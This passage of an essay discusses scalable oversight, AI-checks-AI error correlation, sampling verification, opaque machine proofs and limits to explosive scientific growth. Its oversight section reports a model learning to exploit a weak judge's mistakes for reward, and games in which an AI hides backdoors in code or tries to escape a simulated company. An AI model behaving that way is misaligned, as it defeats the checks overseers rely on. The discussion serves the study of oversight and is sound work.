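*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judgments in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections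 without checking them. Where criticism helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A single critique, which takes less computation than a longer debate, gave almost all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. However, five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests an alternative to debate in which two models work through their differences step by step instead of arguing to win. This improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% compared with debate, but made stronger judges' results about 3% worse.

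Criticism can also protect a judge from a model that is learning to fool it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%. But Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge was biased towards long arguments.

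Dividing the work between humans and AI can save human time more directly. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, against 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, about 15% of the total, the humans were more accurate, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to humans raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing the humans the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%. When the humans also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. The benefit of the evidence also disappeared as raters gained practice.

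All these experiments use a particular gap between the checker and the system it checks. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked what happens as the gap grows. They set models against each other in four games, with a "Guard" trying to catch or resist a "Houdini", and measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do if each trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw the next. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, the estimated chances of success were:

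| Game | What the Guard must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the gap widens. Adding more links makes each step smaller, but every link has to hold, and a chain of five links that each hold 90% of the time holds only 59% of the time. These are simple games played by older models, so the exact percentages deserve little weight today. The percentages can also mislead, because more capable Houdinis did better in the code game mainly by producing more backdoors that worked at all, and they were no better at hiding the ones that worked. Still, the results suggest that better checkers are not enough if the systems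 they check improve faster.

### Checking a sample

Evaluators can also save effort by checking a random sample. If 1% of all results are wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen results contain no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if evaluators check 300 and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If a random sample of n results contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, at the same confidence. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that did not occur in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

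The limit hardly depends on how many results there are. Three hundred checks are as informative about ten million results as about ten thousand, which might seem to solve the problem of overload at a stroke. But 1% of 10,000 results is still 100 wrong ones, and 1% of ten million is 100,000. If people care about the number of errors, and not just the rate, the sample has to grow in proportion to output:

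| Results produced | Errors that 300 clean checks cannot rule out | Clean checks needed to limit errors to about 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |

Sampling is even less reliable for finding rare errors. If one result in a thousand contains a particular flaw, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing it. If one of 10,000 results would be disastrous, a sample of the same size has a 97% chance of missing it. Evaluators can reduce this danger by checking every important result and sampling only the rest, provided they can tell which results are important.

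The calculation also assumes that a checker recognises every error it sees. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero means little until one asks how thoroughly the researchers looked. If checkers notice only half of the errors, 300 clean checks put the limit at 2%, not 1%. If someone has hidden the errors so well that checkers notice only one in a hundred, the limit is 100%, and they learn practically nothing from the clean sample. Drawing the sample after the work is finished at least stops a producer from being careful only with the results it expects someone to check.

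### Who checks the checker?

If people need a second machine to check the first, they presumably need a third to check the second. *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of notes on automated theorem proving, calls this old problem the "cycle of doubt".

One way to keep pace is to make the final checker so small that people can inspect all of it. According to the notes, a weak system that accepts only tiny steps deserves more trust than a powerful one, and the kernel of a proof assistant follows this principle. In *The Ouroboros of ZK*, Firsov and Livshits make a similar case for zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If people formally verify the program that checks these proofs, they can let untrusted parties produce them. This approach is very attractive for AI because nobody would need to trust the AI that found a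 result. But it works only where correctness can be broken down into small mechanical steps, and nobody knows how to write a small program that judges whether a clinical trial is well designed.

For other kinds of work, people can use several independent checkers. Suppose one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept the same false claim only 0.5% of the time. But if the better model's mistakes are all mistakes that the other makes too, the figure is 5%, and the extra checker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

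FA = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

FA ("false agreement") is the share of false claims that both models accept, p₁ and p₂ are their error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Tests of 15 open models found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the models' written answers. With the error rates above, that gives a false-agreement rate of about 2.1%, four times the rate expected if the errors were independent.

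Measurements like this begin to quantify the penalty that Catalini and colleagues assumed for AI checking AI. A factor of four is serious, although missing 2.1% is still better than the 5% that the better model would miss alone. The factor may be higher in practice. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same fixed claims, and they note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's work.

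Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. False agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activity. They also propose a test for shared errors that does not require knowing the truth. Each model judges a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. The test misses a shared error if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

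Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ is worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to produce fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*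 (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so better checkers may be less independent ones.

This is a reason to keep some human checkers even if they are less accurate than machines. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people helped because their accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences where the AI's confidence was low.

The remaining option is to test results against the world. *Trusting the Verifier* holds that only empirical verification ends the cycle of doubt. If a bridge collapses under a test load, its design was bad even if many models approved it. Such tests can be fast for software, but elsewhere they may take years, and people often run them without meaning to. One commenter on Wentworth's post lists zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil among the ideas that seemed good but whose problems emerged only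 after people had built and sold them, sometimes decades later.

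## The case that checked results are not enough without understanding

Some philosophers and mathematicians think that even if machines could check results instantly and without error, this would help but not be enough, because people might know that thousands of results were correct without knowing why any of them was.

### Two notions of proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and released a manuscript and a formal proof in Lean, a proof assistant. Four days later, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) replied in *After Math* that OpenAI had given an answer, but that it was unclear whether this was yet a solution. They distinguish a logical notion of proof from an intelligible one.

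David Hilbert defined the logical notion of proof about a hundred years ago, as Nesterov recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026). A proof in this sense is a list of formal statements. Each statement B is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". A machine can check such a list by matching symbols, without understanding the subject.

An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to each other and reuse. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². A checker can confirm this using n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². Someone who draws sixteen dots in a square can also see why it is true, because the dots split into one corner dot and L-shaped borders of 3, 5 and 7 dots.

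De Toffoli and Duede argue that the two notions used to occur together because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. Mathematicians mainly used the logical notion to verify arguments they already understood. AI separates the two because it can produce a long formal proof that doesn't correspond to any argument a person has grasped.

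De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution must be both correct and intelligible. An argument can convey a grand idea without establishing that the result is true. The mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn made this complaint in 1993 about William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces, which they thought had become a roadblock for others because its proofs were incomplete. De Toffoli and Duede note that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving the Navier–Stokes problem, says it wants a proof because a proof gives understanding as well as certainty.

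Nesterov's essay similarly distinguishes results that are "simply correct" from results that are "mathematically proved", according to Alonso (2026) in *Reseña de «Can AI truly prove anything?»*. Part of this dispute is about the meaning of the word "proof". If everyone agreed to call a Lean file a proof, mathematicians would know and understand exactly as much as before. The important question is how much they lose when they don't understand a result.

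### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a version of this argument fifty years ago. In 1852, Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of England's counties when he noticed that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to prove that four colours are enough for every such map, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*.

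Their proof starts by supposing that some map needs five colours and takes the smallest such map. Appel and Haken found a set of more than a thousand arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in that map. They then used the computer to show that a map containing any of these arrangements could not be the smallest such map. This is a contradiction, so no map needs five colours.

Quanta Magazine (2023) recounts that when Haken announced the proof at a conference, an audience member expected a great ovation but heard polite applause. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) repeats Appel's recollection that at another early talk, listeners over forty could not believe that a computer's proof was correct, while those under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were.

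The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour theorem was the first theorem that people knew partly by experiment. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument, mathematicians traditionally expected a proof to be convincing, formalisable and surveyable, meaning that a person could go through it. Nobody could go through the computer's part of the four-colour proof in a lifetime, so mathematicians had to trust the machine, and they did so because of experience with computers.

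Other philosophers disagreed about what was new in the use of a computer. Paul Teller thought that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the verification of a proof. A student who cannot follow a professor's proof does not conclude that it is a proof in a different sense. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that computation has an empirical element but pointed out that calculation by hand has one too. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem partly from experience, but added that a computer's report can deserve more trust than a human's.

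The worry about errors in the proof of the four-color theorem has largely gone. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version that the proof assistant Coq checked with its small kernel, as Fukui recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026). The complaint about understanding lasted longer. Robin Thomas, who had helped find a simpler computer proof, wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) that the theorem was "not yet fully understood".

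Even so, the four-colour theorem is a mild case. Secco and Pereira borrow a distinction between local surveyability, the ability to check each step, and global surveyability, the ability to see why the steps together are enough. Appel and Haken gave up only local surveyability. They chose the strategy themselves, and it can be explained in a paragraph. When an AI finds both the strategy and the details, people may start without either kind of surveyability.

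### A field that emptied

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston thought that the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people also wanted to understand it, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was true. He compared this with beginners who make a computer print the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that they have no use for the list. In his view, mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and theorems are a means to that end.

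*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget that it was a reply to Jaffe and Quinn and that he was defending the integrity of his own work. Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that understanding comes on many levels. They wrote that Thurston might manage with informal explanations, but that he was extraordinarily able and should be careful about assuming that others could.

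Thurston's best evidence is his own career. As a young man he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and proved several dramatic theorems faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it. Thurston thought the field still had interesting questions. He believed people left because his papers gave conclusions without the background readers needed, and because there were too few theorems that others could get credit for proving.

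He behaved differently in his next field, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, and this field thrived. He sent notes explaining his way of thinking to about 1,200 people, explained the background at length and was slow to publish everything he could prove. He also learned how much a proof depends on its audience. Some parts took two minutes to explain to topologists but an hour to explain to analysts, and for other parts the reverse was true.

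Thurston's foliation theorems were correct, and at least one person understood them, yet they still drove mathematicians out of the field. Machines that produce theorems much faster could do the same to many fields at once. But the evidence is one mathematician's memory of two fields, which surely differed in other ways. Thurston also thought that credit mattered a great deal, so if machines get all the credit for new theorems, young mathematicians may leave even if every proof comes with a perfect explanation.

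### What understanding adds

Understanding a proof often leads to better questions than the one it answers. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines that a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. The theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2, and it had little practical use. Mathematicians would have learned that it was true but would still have had to discover everything that made the eventual proof important. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem a few years later by establishing much of a conjecture that connects two distant parts of mathematics, and others extended his methods to prove the rest of the conjecture.

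Understanding also lets people apply a method to other problems. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist writing as an outsider to mathematics, calls the gap between what mathematicians have certified and what they understand an "understanding debt". He argues that they owe this debt because methods pass from one problem to another only through minds. This looks too strong, since an AI that finds a method can try it on the next problem even if no person understands it. Knowledge could then keep growing while people lost the ability to judge which methods were promising.

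Checking an answer cannot reveal that someone asked the wrong question. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for prime numbers, describes where a certain function equals zero. The function has no value at the point 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere, so its library contained a value at 1 that nobody had chosen. According to Fukui, the mathematicians Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed that an early formal statement of the hypothesis depended on that value. If the value had been zero, the formal statement would have been trivially false, and a machine could have refuted it with a valid proof that was irrelevant to the real conjecture. The value turned out to be about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point, but it took people who understood the conjecture to see the danger.

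Finally, people who understand a result can better judge when to rely on it. This matters more in empirical science than in mathematics, because a formal theorem includes the conditions under which it holds, while an accurate prediction does not. Suppose an AI predicts which steels will resist corrosion, and engineers confirm its predictions in fresh water. An engineer who knows that salt can break down the thin oxide layer protecting stainless steel will test again before using one of these steels at sea, but an engineer who knows only the AI's success rate has no particular reason to.

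### Science that people cannot follow

Humphreys (2008) anticipated this problem in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the output. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A computer can carry out a billion steps in a second, but someone who examined one step per second would need about 32 years to go through them.

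Opacity in the weaker sense is common, because few people know all the relevant facts about even a digital thermometer. It can also end. Humphreys argues that if mathematicians found an exact formula for something scientists now have to simulate, the link between the model and its application would stop being opaque.

Humphreys describes an "anthropocentric predicament" in science done partly by machines, where people have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. He distinguishes this hybrid science from fully automated science, in which human limits would no longer affect how machines represent the world. Hybrid science still has to suit its human users. A complete record of every molecule in a glass of water would not help a physicist who wanted to know about turbulence, an example Humphreys takes from the physicist Steven Weinberg.

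A review of Humphreys's 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives two sources of opacity. A computation may be too fast to follow, or there may be no explicit algorithm linking its inputs to its outputs. People who run a climate simulation chose its equations, much as Appel and Haken chose their strategy, but nobody chose the rule by which a neural network turns a protein's sequence into a predicted shape. Its users therefore cannot rely on knowing what the computation was meant to do.

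People may also fail to notice that they do not understand. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) uses "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation. A search engine returns several documents for the reader to compare, while a chatbot returns one fluent answer, which can make the reader feel knowledgeable without having judged anything.

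A correct explanation can give readers the same unearned confidence as a false one. This effect therefore does not depend on the further claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that language models only continue patterns in text and do not track truth. That claim is hard to reconcile with models that have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Illusions of understanding make Fukui's debt harder to reduce, because mathematicians who know they do not understand a proof can organise a seminar on it, but those who have read a smooth summary may see no need. One way to test a reader's understanding is to change an assumption and ask where the argument breaks.

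Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, describes the same danger in terms of justification. A belief can be justified because it came from a reliable source, or because the believer knows the reasons for it. Hila argues that language models pass on reliable information whose reasons people have already established, and that people who rely on them will stop learning those reasons. The problem could be worse when a machine discovers something new, because there may be no one who knows the reasons.

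### Scientists already rely on what they cannot assess

The best reply is that science has never required people to understand everything they rely on. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He has good reasons to believe that other people have good reasons for these beliefs. If relying on other people in this way were not rational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what it knew.

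Hardwig also rejects the advice to think for oneself whenever possible, because someone who followed it on every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts. A patient who suspects that the doctor is wrong can ask other doctors, but that means relying on more experts.

Scientists also depend on others in this way in their own work. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then analysed the results, and one of them spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. The work isolated 47 events of the kind the physicists were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. None of them could have revised the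 theory in the ways the results might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

Hardwig says that in such cases, either a person can know something without having the evidence, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community knows it and no individual does. Either way, a rule that somebody must understand a whole result would exclude much of modern physics.

If people already defer to strangers, they might as well defer to machines that are more reliable. The mathematician András Juhász makes a related point in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. The aim should be to increase public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries.

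### Where the chain ends

However, Hardwig requires that a chain of people trusting other people end with someone who has the evidence, because nobody can establish a truth merely by finding out what others believe. The 1983 experiment met this requirement because, for each number, someone knew how it had been obtained, even though no one person knew this for all of them.

A formal proof comes close to meeting this standard. The evidence is a public file, and some people understand the kernel well enough to explain why passing its check is a good reason to believe the theorem. Mathematicians traditionally wanted slightly more than this. De Toffoli and Duede's later article, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, written after an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, points out that anyone can in principle check a proof without trusting anybody else. For the longest machine proofs,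 this is impractical. Fukui reports that the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude completed in September 2026 has more than 13 million lines. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 18 years of full-time work. Nobody needs to read it, because people already understand Wiles's proof.

The chain is weaker for an opaque prediction in empirical science because it ends in a record of past successes, which is good evidence for similar cases but much poorer evidence for different ones.

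Human experts can also answer for what they claim. In Hardwig's account, a layperson may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether they are any good. If nobody understands a result, no person can judge objections to it. An AI might be able to, and Hardwig's idea of an expert does not obviously exclude a machine, since it requires only sustained inquiry that makes the expert's views less likely to be mistaken. But he also says laypeople may refuse to defer to an expert who may be biased or dishonest. He thinks bias and dishonesty matter less among experts because experts can test one another's arguments. If no person can match a machine's expertise, only other machines can test its arguments, and they may share its errors.

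Trust in machines is therefore most like trust in human experts when people want to know whether a formal proof is correct, and least like it when they want to adapt a result, challenge it or find out where it fails.

Restoring human understanding would not require everyone to understand everything. It would be enough for a few people to understand each result that others build on, and each of them might understand only a part. Suppose it takes ten people a year to master one important result. A field of 2,000 people who did nothing else could then master 200 such results a year, however many thousands of minor ones machines had also certified.

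## The case that knowledge will not grow explosively

The arguments so far mostly assume that machines will add to knowledge very quickly. Some philosophers, economists and computer scientists doubt this. They accept that AI can produce papers and programs in enormous numbers, but they expect knowledge to grow much more slowly, because good ideas become harder to find and experiments take time.

### What an explosion would require

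Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes that self-improving AI systems would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That would require extremely fast growth over a long time. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

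Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of rapid growth is not enough. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. By 2019, the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion.

He also gives four reasons to expect the growth of machine intelligence to slow: ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up all the others, physical limits constrain growth, and better hardware brings less than proportional gains in intelligence.

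### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad argues that discoveries get harder to make as research proceeds, like catching fish in a deep pond that is never restocked. The first fish are easy to catch, but those that remain are shrewder and live deeper. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one.

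The best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. One of its examples of falling productivity is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That rate held from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. According to the blog Nintil, a later study found the same pattern outside the United States.

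An eighteenfold rise over 21 or 22 doublings means that each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the one before. Suppose AI systems running on the new chips do some of the research, so that each doubling raises total research effort by 20%. Effort then grows faster than difficulty, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If each doubling raises effort by only 10%, the doublings slow down. Harder ideas therefore don't rule out an explosion if AI can increase research effort quickly enough. Thorstad replies that easy ideas run out no matter who does the research, which is true but doesn't show whether effort or difficulty would grow faster.

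Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether exponential growth is a sensible baseline. After 25 doublings, the next one adds about 32 million times as many transistors to a chip as the first did. Even if that doubling takes 25 times as many researchers, each of them adds more than a million times as many transistors. So the large fall in researchers' productivity appears only when their output is counted in doublings rather than transistors.

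The choice of unit also matters for evaluation, because referees' workload depends on how many new papers appear. A literature that grows by 5% a year adds 50 papers when it contains 1,000 and 50,000 when it contains a million. Steady growth could therefore overwhelm referees even at a rate that economists find disappointing.

### Hardware and intelligence

Chips are the clearest example of the physical limits Thorstad describes. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if too much energy passes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Engineers may find ways around some of these limits, but he expects growth to slow in the meantime.

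He also doubts that better hardware makes machines proportionally more intelligent. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey in which Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

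This objection also depends on the unit of measurement, which weakens it. The survey measured chess and Go performance with Elo ratings, and every extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving its odds exponentially. Discoveries also tend to have thresholds. A slowly improving system may fail to prove a theorem for years and then prove it, and the proof is just as new to the referees however much the system improved in between.

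### The arguments for an explosion

Thorstad then examines two leading defences of the singularity hypothesis. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Each generation of AI would then improve on the last by at least as much as the last had improved on its predecessor. As evidence, Chalmers says that a relatively small difference between Alan Turing and an average human enabled Turing to design a computer, when the average human would design nothing of importance.

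Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so it cannot show that the same relationship would hold through a long series of improvements. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing such systems, so intelligence and design ability are different.

Bostrom's defence starts from a formula:

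rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. If a system's design effort is proportional to its intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I².

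Bostrom bases this assumption on Moore's law and progress in software, which he thinks together doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that intelligence did not double whenever hardware did, and that the research effort behind the hardware rose eighteenfold. This seems to be his strongest point, since the historical record suggests that recalcitrance was rising.

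Thorstad argues that defenders of an explosion have not given good reasons to expect one, though he does not claim that one is impossible. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025) by defending both a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety. In an interview with Haimes, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad said that the weak version drops both accelerating growth and vastly superhuman intelligence, and called it an entirely different claim.

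He may be right about that, but an epistemic singularity needs only the weaker claim.

How much merely competent AI researchers would add to knowledge depends partly on whether a thousand copies of one can contribute as much as a thousand different researchers. In an online discussion of the paper, Kirk-Giannini argued that as a company hires more people, it has to settle for weaker ones, whereas every copy is as good as the original. A critic replied that a company staffed by copies of one engineer would have all of that engineer's blind spots. Copies may well be excellent at working through a thousand separate tasks but poor at noticing that they have all made the same mistake. If so, their shared mistakes would slow discovery as well as weaken checking.

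### More papers, slower progress

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, an essay from July 2025, go further and suggest that producing more papers can slow science down. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by every measure they found, progress was constant or slowing. They call this the production-progress paradox and give several kinds of evidence for it besides the work of Bloom and colleagues:

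- Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists considered the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite huge increases in funding and staff.
- Matt Clancy found that in 1970, 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes were less than about 20 years old. By 2015 the figure was 50%.
- Staša Milojević counted the unique phrases in the titles of papers, as a rough measure of how many ideas science covers. The count stopped growing in the early 2000s.
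- Park and colleagues found that "disruptive" papers make up a shrinking share of the literature, although their number has stayed roughly constant.

None of these measures is very good. Park and colleagues count a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. By this measure, AlphaFold, the AI system for predicting protein structures that won its makers a share of a Nobel Prize, was not disruptive. Prizes may be going to older discoveries only because committees have become slower to recognise new ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that total progress may not have slowed. They are more confident that each paper, researcher and dollar now yields less progress, and the evidence supports that.

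Narayanan and Kapoor do not think scientific progress has lagged because the easy discoveries have already been made. Physicists in the 1890s thought their field was nearly finished, just before it was transformed, and new tools keep opening new fields, such as molecular biology and computer science. They place more of the blame on the overproduction of papers. A scientist can read only so many papers a year, so as the number grows, attention goes to those that are already famous and new ideas are less likely to be noticed. Universities also reward scientists for publishing often, which discourages risky projects that might yield one paper after years of work. Using AI to write more papers would increase output without removing these obstacles to progress.

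Early evidence on AI fits this account. In their *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to two US senators, Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study by Hao and colleagues, which found that scientists who used AI published 67% more papers than their peers, received three times as many citations and became team leaders four years earlier. But research that used AI moved towards problems with plenty of data, and the range of topics narrowed. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* notes that AI may not have caused the career benefits, because the study shows only an association. Ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner.

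Programming has a similar gap between output and progress, since AI has increased the amount of code much more than the number of software releases.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, evaluation is the bottleneck. Their argument then extends the overload argument by adding that overload slows the growth of knowledge itself. Slow progress would not show that evaluators were keeping up, because it could result from their having fallen behind.

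### The bottleneck limit

Even an AI that thought instantly would have to wait for experiments and construction to finish. Doctors have to follow patients for five years to find out whether a cancer drug improves five-year survival. Biologists who study ageing in mice have to let the mice grow old. Better chips and power stations require people to mine materials and build factories, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of this could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

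A short calculation shows how much such delays matter. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and nothing can speed up a share h of the work. AI does the rest s times as fast. The project now takes

T = h + (1 − h)/s

and the total speed-up is 1/T. As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. T therefore never falls below h, and the speed-up never exceeds 1/h. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

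| Share of work that stays slow | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If 10% of the work stays at its present pace, making AI a hundred times faster at the other 90% speeds up the whole about ninefold, and even an infinitely fast AI could speed it up only tenfold. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman recounts a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. For that tenfold speed-up, no more than 10% of the work could stay at its present pace.

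The formula assumes that a laboratory keeps dividing its money between tasks in the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) lets the laboratory move money to the tasks that are still slow, which raises the limit. Suppose the slow tasks take a share x of both the spending and the time, and the other tasks become free and instant. The laboratory can then spend 1/x times as much on the slow tasks, which in his model makes them 1/x times faster. All the work now takes x² of the original time, so the total speed-up is 1/x².

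Wages are about two thirds of research spending. If AI takes over 90% of human research tasks, the remaining tenth accounts for a fifteenth of the original spending, and progress becomes at most 15 × 15 = 225 times faster. If AI takes over only 25%, the remaining tasks account for half of the original spending, and progress becomes at most 2 × 2 = 4 times faster.

These larger speed-ups are possible only where spending more makes the work go faster. A laboratory can hire more technicians to prepare samples, but it can't shorten a five-year follow-up by spending more. For that kind of work, 1/h is the better guide to the possible speed-up.

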